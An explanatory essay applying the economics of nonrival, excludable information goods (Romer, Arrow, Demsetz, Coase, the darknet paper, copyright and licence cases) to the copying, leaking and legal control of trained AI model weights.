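# Nonrival information goods and why they resist control once produced

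## What makes an information good different from a physical one

An information good is a good whose value lies in content that people can copy, such as a text, a song, a computer program or the file of numbers that a company saves when it finishes training an AI model. The first copy may take years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, but each later copy costs next to nothing. As a result, the buyer of a single copy can supply everybody else, a problem that publishers, record companies and software firms have long faced. Some AI developers and governments now face it too, because they want to limit who holds the most capable trained models. How far they can do so depends on two properties of a good that people often confuse.

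### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use prevents another's, and nonrival if it does not. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer took both properties from the study of public finance and put them at the centre of a theory of economic growth.

Most of what people buy is rival, meaning that more for one user leaves less for the next. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, mentions irrigation water and a surgeon's skills as examples. The recipe for oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, a few minerals and salts, and a little sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration, is nonrival. Although the sugar is rival, a village that adopts the recipe leaves just as much of it for every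 other village.

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good. The examples below come from a companion paper, Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*

| | Excludable | Hard or impossible to exclude from |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | A private car | A parking space at a shopping centre |
| Nonrival | Software under copyright or copy protection | Basic science, such as the physics behind the transistor |

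Rivalry is a physical property that law cannot change, while excludability depends on both law and technology and comes in degrees. A parking space is rival because two cars cannot occupy it at once, but guarding it would cost more than it is worth, so in practice whoever arrives first takes it. A barrier and a ticket machine would make the space excludable without making it any less rival. Software is nonrival, and encryption and copyright make it more excludable, while a cracked copy on a file-sharing site makes it less so. Some goods are nonrival only up to a point. The right to swim laps in a pool, for example, is excludable, but it becomes rival once the lanes fill up. Economists call this a club good.

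A public good is both nonrival and nonexcludable, but people often assume that any nonrival good is a public good. Even professionals make this mistake. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer recalls that a young macroeconomist seemed almost astonished when he explained that nonrivalry is a claim about production possibilities, while excludability depends on the rules a society chooses. The nonrivalry of model weights does not settle whether an owner can keep them from others, but it does mean that possession alone will not exclude anyone. Having a car keeps everyone else from having it, but someone who has a file must add locks, contracts or laws to keep others from having the same file.

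Theft looks odd for the same reason. Romer collected cases from the newspapers of the time, among them a firm under investigation for using illicitly acquired drawings of General Electric's turbine blades, a design in which General Electric said it had invested more than $200 million. General Electric still had its drawings and could go on making blades. What it stood to lose was being the only one who could. (A further inconvenience for the owner is that nothing goes missing, so a theft may pass unnoticed.)

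Romer contrasts a design with a human skill such as the ability to add. The skill is tied to a body, which can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Model weights store some of what used to be human skill in a form that, like a design, can be copied. Training a second model from scratch might also cost as much as training the first, but copying the weights makes that unnecessary.

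### The first copy and all the others

Nonrivalry can also be described in terms of cost. If we count the physical carrier, such as the sheet of paper or the disk, as the good, then a nonrival good is one whose first unit is expensive to produce and whose later units are nearly free. In Romer's example, General Electric may have spent millions of dollars on engineering to produce the first drawing of a blade, but it can make the second with a photocopier.

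Call the first-copy cost *F*. It is the cost of producing the good for the first time, and it does not depend on how many copies follow. Call the marginal cost *c*, the cost of supplying one more unit. If *c* stays constant, *q* copies cost *F* + *cq* in total, and dividing by *q* gives the average cost of a copy:

average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose that a studio spends $10 million on a video game and then $1 per download on bandwidth and payment fees.

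| Copies supplied | Average cost per copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000,001 |
| 1,000 | $10,001 |
| 100,000 | $101 |
| 1,000,000 | $11 |
| 10,000,000 | $2 |
| 100,000,000 | $1.10 |

Creating an information good costs a fixed amount, *F*, and each copy costs a further *c*. The average cost per copy falls towards *c* as more copies are made but never reaches it, so a seller who charges only *c* never recovers *F*, as Romer proved.

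The formula also fits a chair factory, at least at first. If design and tooling cost $100,000 and each chair takes $60 of wood and labour, a thousand chairs cost $160 each and a hundred thousand cost $61 each. But the average can never fall below $60, and anyone copying the chair also has to pay roughly that for each one. Past a certain output, *c* also starts to rise, because the factory is full and the owner has to add night shifts. Neither limit matters much for a file. Someone copying the game pays even less than the studio does, since the studio's dollar includes payment fees.

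### How large a model is, and what a copy costs

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a text into numbers, combines them with an enormous set of stored numbers, and predicts what comes next. The stored numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, on thousands of specialised processors over weeks or months, until the predictions are good, and the developer then saves them in a file. Anyone with this file, the model's code and suitable computers can run the model without further contact with the company that made it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, while others offer hosted models, keeping the file and letting customers send queries to the model over the internet.

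The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly store a parameter in two bytes, or round it to one byte or half a byte to save space. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives sizes for a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that convert to about 61 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 31 gigabytes at one, close to the calculated 60 and 30.

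A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which data centres have had for years, carries ten billion bits a second, so copying the model takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger than that, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published the weights in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported a download of 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stores the parameters at about four bits each, which the cloud company Hyperstack calculates as 1.4 terabytes before overhead. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial exams. Copying K3 takes about 21 minutes at 10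 gigabits a second. On a 100-megabit home connection it takes about a day and a half, which is slow but practical, and the copy fits on a single two-terabyte drive.

Copying an information good costs something. Romer acknowledged this for designs in general, but argued that the cost does not matter as long as it is trivial compared with the cost of creating the design. At an assumed transfer price of ten cents a gigabyte, one copy of Kimi K3 costs $156.

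Creating a model costs far more than copying one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the costliest single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Even a $100 million training run, which is below that range, would cost about 640,000 times as much as the $156 copy. The training estimates are rough, and the copying and training figures are for different companies' models, but copying would still be far cheaper if the ratio were off by a factor of ten in either direction.

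What counts as the first-copy cost, *F*, is less obvious. For the developer, it is considerably more than the cost of the final run that produces the file, because it also includes experiments and staff. In an earlier analysis of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI put staff at 29 to 49 percent of development cost. A competitor might pay much less because, as Epoch AI notes, one who learns what worked at the frontier could skip most of the exploration. A leading developer therefore has two nonrival goods to protect, the weights and the knowledge of how to produce them, and securing the weights does not protect the knowledge.

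Scarcity returns when someone runs the model. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and none had to wait for another to finish with the weights. But running the model takes many processors. A user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two machines with eight Nvidia H200 processors each, about 2.3 terabytes of memory in all. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for serving customers at scale. Such a cluster can handle many queries at once, but when it reaches its limit, the next customer waits or gets slower answers. Computing time is therefore rival, and it is a complement to the weights because nobody can use them without it. A hosted model bundles the two, so it resembles the swimming pool. Someone who steals the file gets all of the nonrival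 part in twenty minutes but still has to find processors for every hour of use.

### Where AI models fit in the table

Three recent works assign AI models to different places in this scheme, and much of the disagreement comes from classifying different objects.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) classifies the file of trained weights as nonrival and "excludable until leaked". It also says that nearly all of the value of weights comes from combining them with computing power, data and expertise, and concludes that a company that publishes its weights may be acting strategically rather than giving its investment away.

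Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, consider open-weight models from the position of a would-be user. They call weights alone "inert" and class a frontier model as an impure public good or a club good because it needs private computing and energy. They compare it to a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue has grown so vast that ordinary readers must hire a guide. The comparison is fair for Kimi K3 but less so for the 31-gigabyte model above, which a well-equipped home computer can run, and Tan and colleagues themselves grant that local use has made massive progress. Users can also rent processors from cloud companies instead of owning them.

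*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classifies language models as quasi-public goods, but what it classifies is closer to a service than to an information good. It scores five models from 0 to 1 on nonrivalry, openness and net benefit to society, then averages the three scores. Meta's open-weight Llama comes first with 0.767 and ChatGPT last with 0.383. The nonrivalry scores are hard to accept as a description of the models' weights. Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone may copy, gets 0.30, while Claude, which Anthropic offers only as a hosted model, gets 0.98. The reason seems to be that the paper measures nonrivalry by limits on query rates and by numbers of users or downloads, so the scores reflect crowding on servers, which does not occur when people use their own copies of a file.

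Their account of excludability is more useful. They treat it as a matter of degree, which the firm chooses by weighing immediate profit against the users, technology and reputation that openness would bring. OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4 as the company became less open. Darapaneni and colleagues treat excludability as closer to all-or-nothing, since a single leak ends it permanently. The two accounts are compatible if they are applied to each file separately. After publishing GPT-2, OpenAI could still withhold GPT-4 but could not recall GPT-2.

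But the switch leaves out half of Romer's definition, because excludability depends on law as well as secrecy. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but its licence, as Willison describes it, requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The requirement applies to any business that sells access to hosted models and whose group revenue passes $20 million within twelve months. People disagree about whether an owner can keep others from having a nonrival good, partly because they disagree about whether such terms bind anyone who prefers to ignore them.

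There are four main views on whether owners can control an information good after release. The bleakest for the owner is that releasing a single copy ends control, because everyone who has a copy can supply others. Some argue that law and technology can still exclude people from a nonrival good, as copyright and encryption have done, imperfectly, for software. Others think many people who copy would pay for something easier, so they expect a reasonable price and a convenient service to reduce copying more than policing does. Still others hold that restrictions can only delay the spread of copies, and should be judged by how many months they add and what somebody does with that time.

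## The view that one released copy ends control

The case for giving up on control starts with the customer, who can supply copies to others without having to recover the cost of producing the first one. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow worked out the consequences for an inventor who wants to be paid.

### The buyer as a rival supplier

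Suppose that a firm spends $1 million finding a cheaper way to make cement and sells the instructions for $50,000. The first buyer can resell them for $30,000 and is in profit after two sales. Each of those customers can undercut the price again. Without special legal protection, Arrow wrote, "any one purchaser can destroy the monopoly". (His better-known paradox, that a buyer cannot value information before seeing it, is a separate difficulty.)

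Arrow concluded that owners can keep an effective monopoly on information only by using it themselves and selling it to nobody. He thought this a poor solution because it wastes something others could use at almost no extra cost, and because the owner may not be the one who can do most with it. A hosted model is a modern version of this arrangement, but it partly solves the second problem because customers such as hospitals can use the model in ways the developer would never have thought of.

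In Arrow's account, law can help only in part. Using information productively reveals some of it, and employees carry it with them when they change firms. It is also hard to separate one item of information from similar ones. Arrow imagines researchers who discover, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let them charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But another inventor who hears of the result may use it to choose chemically related metals to test, and a patent law that required payment for this use would have to be impossibly intricate.

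All of these leaks have counterparts in AI. Engineers who change jobs take with them what they know about training, and a model's answers reveal something about the model, which makes distillation (training one model on another's outputs) possible. Arrow was writing about incentives to invent, and he saw an advantage in the leaks because free distribution makes the best use of existing information when copying costs nothing. That advantage doesn't help someone who wants to keep a dangerous model from certain people.

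### The darknet argument

Arrow's buyer still needs a way to reach other people. Forty years later, Biddle, England and two colleagues argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) that computer networks supply one, and that copy protection cannot stop it. All four were engineers at Microsoft, a company with an interest in copy protection, and they presented the paper at a workshop on digital rights management, as LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* reported. The paper uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing programs to copied discs passed between friends, rather than the hidden websites the word now suggests.

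They made three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

This view depends mainly on its first assumption. A seller of protected films gives each customer a locked file and a device that unlocks it. In a passage quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2007), a technology policy blog, the writer Cory Doctorow explains that this is much harder than protecting email. Encryption keeps an email from outsiders, but the person who receives a protected film is also the person the seller wants to guard against. The customer's player has to unlock the film to show it, so the customer already has everything needed to unlock it.

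Most customers cannot extract an unlocked copy of a copy-protected film. But one expert can, and anyone who receives that copy can play and share it without expertise. A single extraction therefore defeats the protection on every copy, however well the other million customers' players work.

With some protection systems, a method that defeats one device defeats all others of its kind. Biddle and colleagues call such systems weak against "break once, break everywhere". DVD encryption was one example. The program that broke it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although an American law in principle made developing it a crime. A stronger system would have forced attackers to start again with each player, but people could still have copied and shared any film already extracted.

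Open-weight models have no lock on the file, but many developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that malicious users can remove safety features and then share the altered model. Others can then use that copy without knowing how to remove the features themselves.

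Biddle and colleagues thought the law had some power over the networks. Lawsuits had closed the early music servers, and then Napster, because both relied on a central computer that a court could reach. Biddle and colleagues expected that if courts also closed the decentralised networks, sharing would retreat to groups of friends. Since most people belong to several groups, such as a family, a school and a workplace, a few enthusiasts would be enough to carry popular files from one to the next.

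People who apply the argument to AI often overlook its limit. Biddle and colleagues were writing about works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and they excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, easily meets their first assumption. The weights of a hosted model are an industrial secret, so whether they leak depends on how many people hold them and how careful those people are.

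### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that *n* holders each have a probability *p* of leaking the file in a given year. One holder keeps it safe with probability 1 − *p*, and if the holders are independent, all of them keep it safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Holders | Each leaks with probability 1% | Each leaks with probability 0.1% |
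|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |

If each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking a copy in a given year, a leak within the year becomes more likely than not with the 69th holder. More years raise the risk just as more holders do, so ten holders over ten years run the same risk as a hundred holders over one. For a mass-market product, no realistic amount of care is enough to prevent a leak. If a million people buy a film and only one in 100,000 of them would leak it, the chance of a leak is 99.995 percent.

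The percentages are illustrations, and both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Holders are not independent if they all run the same security software, because one flaw can expose all of them. Taken alone, this means the formula overstates the chance of a leak. If either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance is 1 percent however many holders there are. But attackers gain much more from a flaw shared by 500 holders, which raises *p*. The value of *p* also isn't fixed, since people try harder to steal a famous model than an obscure one.

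Choosing holders carefully also helps because some are more likely to leak than others. If 99 careful holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking and one careless holder has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 28 percent. Dropping 50 of the careful holders only lowers it to 24 percent, while dropping the careless one lowers it to 9 percent. An owner who can tell which holder is careless should therefore deal with that holder before trying to shorten the list.

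This matters for a compromise that several people have proposed. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, argues that attempts to keep particular actors from public information would probably be "porous and ineffective". It suggests instead that developers might restrict the riskiest models to vetted researchers, who would have access to all of a model's components. With 500 such researchers, keeping the chance of a leak below 10 percent a year would require each researcher's annual chance of leaking to be no more than about one in 4,700. That seems a difficult standard for university departments to meet. With only ten researchers, each could be about fifty times as likely to leak for the same overall risk.

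Arrow's solution, in which only the owner uses the information, reduces *n* to one in theory. In practice, a company with 500 employees who can read the file looks rather like 500 holders. The company's advantage is that it can reduce the number of people with access, monitor them and keep the file on machines it controls.

### Unnoticed thefts and copies that nobody can recall

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own file, just as General Electric still had its drawings, so it can detect the theft only through other evidence, such as a record of unusual network traffic or the appearance of the copy in public. The number of known leaks is therefore only a lower bound on the total, and a developer with no known leaks cannot infer from this that *p* is small.

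Defenders of open-weight models use this view against closed ones. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed the letter.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 post that the risk of theft was a reason to publish AI models. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and that most technology companies were far from making it harder. He concluded that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them and would put American allies and smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

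The premise about theft may well be right, but the darknet argument also requires the thief to share the copy. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, since publishing the file would give everyone else the same advantage. Secrecy has then failed against one government but may still be working against everyone else, including criminals.

Meta has acted as though secrecy still has some value. In July 2025, Fortune quoted Zuckerberg as saying that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In August 2026, Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised larger ones, Reuters reported. Being careful about which models to release makes sense only if withholding a model keeps it from at least some people.

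Information goods are also harder to recall than physical goods. Recovering a stolen car takes it away from the thief, but finding a stolen file may leave other copies in use. Suppose that 1,000 people have downloaded a model and that the authorities have a 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each copy, which is far higher than is realistic. On average, ten copies would survive, and any one of them could be used to replace all the rest. The chance that none would survive is about one in 23,000.

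An owner who publishes a model loses the power to withdraw it from everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3. It could take down its own page, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, determined users could still get the file from anyone who had stored it or posted it elsewhere.

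*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a developer can no longer monitor how a downloaded copy is used, cut off abusers or update its safeguards. Whoever has the copy can alter it, combine it with other models and pass on the result without the developer knowing.

People who disagree sharply about what to do with open-weight models agree that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. The industry letter, written to head off restrictions on these models, acknowledges that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

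### Available somewhere, but not in wide use

Even after a file leaks, most people who might want it may not get it or be able to use it. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated copy protection would be useless if files could reach everyone instantly, but that even weak protection would work very well if people shared only within isolated groups. Real networks fall in between. In 2002, music was easy to find and quick to download, but a film took so long that only determined or very price-conscious users bothered when they could rent it for a few dollars.

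Their list of what a darknet needs also includes a device that can play the copies. For a song, any home computer would do. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly predicts that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced actors. The barrier is much lower for small models such as Muse Glimmer, which runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card. Companies that rent out processors or run models for others also lower the barrier, although a government can find a company more easily than a file. According to Lawfare, one measure under discussion in Washington would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

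A leak may also do less damage than Arrow's argument implies when the customers are businesses. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to corporations were less exposed, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. A firm selling access to stolen weights would struggle to sign up a bank, for example, so the original developer could keep most of its revenue even after the weights leaked.

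Whether an owner can tolerate some copies outside its control depends on why it wanted control. A film studio can tolerate a few percent of its audience watching pirated copies. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop. In that case, even one competent group with a copy is too many. This is partly why Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would keep the models from law-abiding firms, and "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The cost of hardware has a similar weakness as a safeguard because it prices out amateurs long before governments or well-funded criminal groups.

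## The view that exclusion can be built by law and technology

Almost all goods, including physical ones, are excludable only because people make them so. Anyone can walk onto a field until someone fences it, and anyone could take an unlocked car in a country with no police. Romer thought of computer code in much the same way, with copyright and encryption as the fences. On this view, even a file that anyone can copy in twenty minutes can be made excludable, though doing so is expensive.

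Romer also had indirect evidence that legal and technical barriers work. He observed that private firms produce the vast majority of new designs, which they would have little reason to do if competitors could immediately take the whole benefit. The designs must therefore be at least partially excludable. That seems right, but a firm can recover its costs even if many people use its design without paying. Keeping a dangerous model from everyone requires much stronger barriers than making a profit does.

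### When a fence is worth its cost

Romer's parking space was not worth guarding, for a reason the economist Harold Demsetz had already given in *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* (1964). A shopping plaza with free parking also attracts people who buy nothing. Its owner could free some spaces by charging, but collecting fees also costs money. Where land is cheap, building a few extra spaces for the free-loaders costs less than collecting fees. Demsetz therefore expected free parking to be more common in suburbs than in town centres.

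Suppose non-shoppers take up 50 spaces in a shopping plaza's car park, and a barrier and attendants would cost $60,000 a year. In a suburb where each space costs $400 a year, the non-shoppers cost the plaza $20,000, so it should leave the car park open. In a town centre where each space costs $4,000, they cost it $200,000, so the barrier and attendants are worth paying for.

The same comparison works for any good. Let *W* be the owner's income with exclusion, *N* the income without it, and *E* the cost of excluding people. Exclusion pays if *W* − *E* is greater than *N*, which is the same as:

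*E* < *W* − *N*

An owner should therefore compare the cost of exclusion with the income it adds, rather than with the good's total value. A software company that earns most of its money from support contracts may gain little by restricting access to its program, even if the program is valuable. If *N* alone covers the first-copy cost, the company will produce the program even if it can't exclude anyone.

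Mackaay (1990), in *Economic Incentives in Markets for Information and Innovation*, treats the cost of exclusion as a production cost that inventors can reduce, as barbed wire did for cattle ranching. The more valuable a good is, the more reason people have to invent better ways to exclude others from it. But Demsetz warned that technical progress may reduce the cost of building parking spaces faster than the cost of charging for them. For information goods, computers reduced the cost of copying as well as the cost of encryption.

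Some of the cost of exclusion falls on people other than the owner, and an owner who considers only *E* leaves this part out. Mackaay gives the example of the Anton Piller order, which English courts developed in the 1970s. It lets a copyright holder search a defendant's premises and seize copies, after a hearing that the defendant does not attend. Courts reserved it for exceptional cases against commercial pirates. Mackaay wrote that enforcing the ban on copying music at home just as literally might mean intruding into people's privacy "in frightening ways".

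Protection works only while breaking it costs more than the thief expects to gain, so the owner has to be able to afford protection that strong. A commercial pirate will give up when the profit disappears, but a hobbyist who enjoys breaking protection may not, and a government that wants a rival's best model can outspend almost any company.

For model weights, the larger difficulty is that the owner's income is a poor measure of the value of keeping them secret. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from a hosted model and would earn $1.5 billion if the weights were public. It could reasonably spend up to $500 million a year on guarding them. Two years later, newer models have taken most of the customers, and keeping the old weights secret adds only $10 million a year to the developer's income. The developer now has little commercial reason to guard them well, although the old model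 can still help someone make a weapon. If the public wants the weights to stay secret, somebody else has to pay for the security or require the developer to.

### Demsetz's reply to Arrow

Arrow favoured distributing existing information free, but recognised that this would leave no reward for producing it. Property rights restore the reward by keeping some people from using the information, so the better they work, the more of its value is lost. Arrow expected private firms to invest too little in research, and concluded that the ideal solution would require the government, or another body that does not depend on profit, to finance research.

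Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that the second half of this argument does not follow from the first. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" because it compares a real market with an ideal, finds that the market falls short, and recommends an alternative without examining how that would work in practice. He wrote that whether government would do better "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, 2023). The Fraser chapter, which is sympathetic to Demsetz, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and then awards the prize to the second.

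Demsetz identified three fallacies in Arrow's paper:

- **The grass is always greener.** Arrow assumed that public funding would correct the market's mistakes. Demsetz replied that officials also avoid risks, especially the risk of losing an election.
- **The free lunch.** Arrow noted that inventors cannot insure themselves against every risk, and called the result inefficient. Demsetz answered that insurance costs something to provide. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.
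- **People could be different.** Arrow counted it as a defect that insured people take less care. Demsetz saw this as a cost of dealing with human beings, which any other arrangement would also have to bear.

Demsetz was a little hard on Arrow, who did discuss some of the problems of government funding at the end of his paper, as Demsetz acknowledged. Demsetz's reply also does not show that markets do better. Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz* notes that he conceded ideal government intervention might improve matters. According to *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), a blog summary of the article, he also found it credible that abolishing a legal monopoly would increase wealth, which makes it awkward to cite him in defence of patents.

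Mackaay writes that if people fail to reach a bargain because bargaining costs too much, the existing situation is the best attainable. But legislatures and courts affect the costs of bargaining and enforcement, so changing the law may make a better situation attainable.

Demsetz's method is useful for thinking about model weights because both sides can make the mistake of judging by an ideal. Someone who dismisses secrecy because some weights will leak is comparing it with a perfect vault. Someone who proposes a licensing authority and assumes it will pick only careful holders is expecting people to behave better than they do. The comparison should be between real arrangements, based on how many people get the file under each and what burdens each imposes.

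Demsetz's 1964 article more directly answers the claim that nonrival goods should be free. A toll on an uncrowded bridge may turn away cars that could cross at no cost, but without one, nobody learns what the bridge is worth to its users or whether they would pay for a second. The tax that replaces the toll also does some damage, because it discourages whatever is taxed. A toll is therefore worth having if it is cheap to collect and the information is valuable.

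Courts and scholars later used Demsetz's work to argue that anyone who benefits from intellectual property without paying is "free riding" and ought to be stopped. Lemley describes and opposes this trend in *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* (2004). In *Evaluating the Demsetzian Trend in Copyright Law*, Frischmann argues that benefits that spill over to others do not necessarily distort anything. This fits the cost formula, because a maker has to recover the first-copy cost, but value that others enjoy beyond that need not discourage production.

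### How lighthouse owners collected their tolls

For more than a century, economists used the lighthouse as their standard example of a service that nobody could withhold from those who did not pay. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that no one would build a lighthouse for personal gain, because the builder could not make passing ships pay. Paul Samuelson repeated the point in his textbook. In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Ronald Coase (1974) complained that none of these economists had studied how lighthouses actually operated.

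In England, the main lighthouse authority was Trinity House, an old seamen's guild that was reluctant to spend its money. Between 1610 and 1675 it built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. By 1820 England and Wales had 46 lighthouses, of which private individuals had built 34. When Parliament decided to bring all the lighthouses under Trinity House, the owners of the one on the Skerries received £445,000. But Henry Winstanley had spent £8,000 on the Eddystone lighthouse and taken in only £4,000 when a storm swept it away in 1703, killing him.

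To charge for a lighthouse in England, a builder first obtained a patent from the Crown, which granted the right to build it and charge ships a set toll. Agents then collected the toll in port, based on the ship's size and the lighthouses it had passed. No builder enforced payment by switching off the light when a ship that had not paid came into range, a method Arrow once imagined and Coase called "surrealist". The toll worked because captains also needed a harbour to unload cargo, and access to a harbour was easy to control. Ships that passed the English coast without calling at a British port paid nothing.

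Samuelson's second objection was that even a toll that could be collected would be wasteful if it turned a ship away, since serving one more ship costs the lighthouse nothing. The dues Coase described largely avoided this problem. Ships in foreign trade paid only for their first six voyages in a year, and coastal ships only for their first ten, so most ships had no reason to cut back on voyages. A software subscription similarly charges a fixed fee and nothing for each additional use.

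Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, with government limited to establishing and enforcing property rights. *Lighthouses*, an overview of the debate, reports that economists then began to use the lighthouse as a symbol of private provision, but that more recent studies have found varying mixes of private and public finance. Coase's own account also describes state involvement. The Crown granted the right to charge a toll and decided the amount, and the agents who collected it were commonly customs officials. A service often cited as a market success therefore relied heavily on the state. Still, the case shows that a good can look impossible to charge for until someone finds the right place to collect, which for the largest AI models may be the data centre.

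### What the law forbids, and to whom

Like the Crown's lighthouse patents, a modern patent grants exclusive rights. It forbids everyone else from making, using or selling an invention, even people who come up with it independently. In the United States it generally lasts 20 years from the date of application. In return, the inventor has to publish how the invention works.

Competitors often design around a patent, and courts strike some down. A patent applies only in the country that granted it. The holder also has to bring and pay for any lawsuit, so the right is worth little to an inventor who can't afford one. Publication is the worst feature for anyone worried about misuse, because it gives the instructions to people who will ignore the patent.

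Copyright forbids people to copy, distribute or adapt a work without permission. It applies to everyone, but it does not stop someone from independently writing something similar. American copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, or usually 95 years from publication when a company owns the work from the start. It protects an author's expression but not the facts, ideas or methods in the work, so a competitor can write a different program that does the same job. It also works badly against private copying, because a publisher cannot sue a million people who each make a copy at home.

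The law protects a trade secret for no fixed term, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids others to steal the secret or disclose it in breach of a duty. These rules bind employees, business partners and thieves, as well as anyone who receives the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that it was stolen or wrongly disclosed. Competitors may still discover the same thing independently or work it out by taking apart a product they bought. If the secret becomes generally known, it loses its protection, though the owner can still sue the person who leaked it.

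A contract is the most flexible of the four, since it can forbid almost anything the parties agree on for whatever period they choose, but it is also the narrowest because it binds only the people who accepted it.

### How a licence protected what copyright did not

Two American cases about telephone directories show how these instruments work together. Rural Telephone, a small company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories covering larger areas, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist copied them anyway. Rural could prove the copying because it had planted fictitious listings, four of which appeared in Feist's directory.

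In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled for Feist. Names and telephone numbers are facts, and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Rural had worked to collect them, but the court held that work alone is not enough for copyright.

This was a problem for ProCD, which had spent more than $10 million combining the listings from over 3,000 directories into one database. It sold the database on CD-ROM for about $150 to private users and for more to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and offered the listings on a website for less than ProCD charged businesses.

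The consumer version's licence limited it to non-commercial use. The box carried a notice that there were terms inside, and the software displayed them on screen. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that Zeidenberg could have returned the product if he found the terms unacceptable. ProCD had used a contract to protect the same kind of facts that the Supreme Court had left anyone free to copy.

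Zeidenberg argued that copyright law overrode any such contract. The court disagreed because copyright is a right against the whole world, while a contract affects only its parties. It observed that someone who found one of ProCD's disks in the street would not be bound by the licence. Copyright would still have protected the search program on the disk. A stranger who copied the listings from Zeidenberg's website presumably would not have been bound by the licence either. ProCD won because the person who released its data was a customer it could identify. If he had posted the listings anonymously, the contract would still have been valid, but ProCD would have had nobody to enforce it against.

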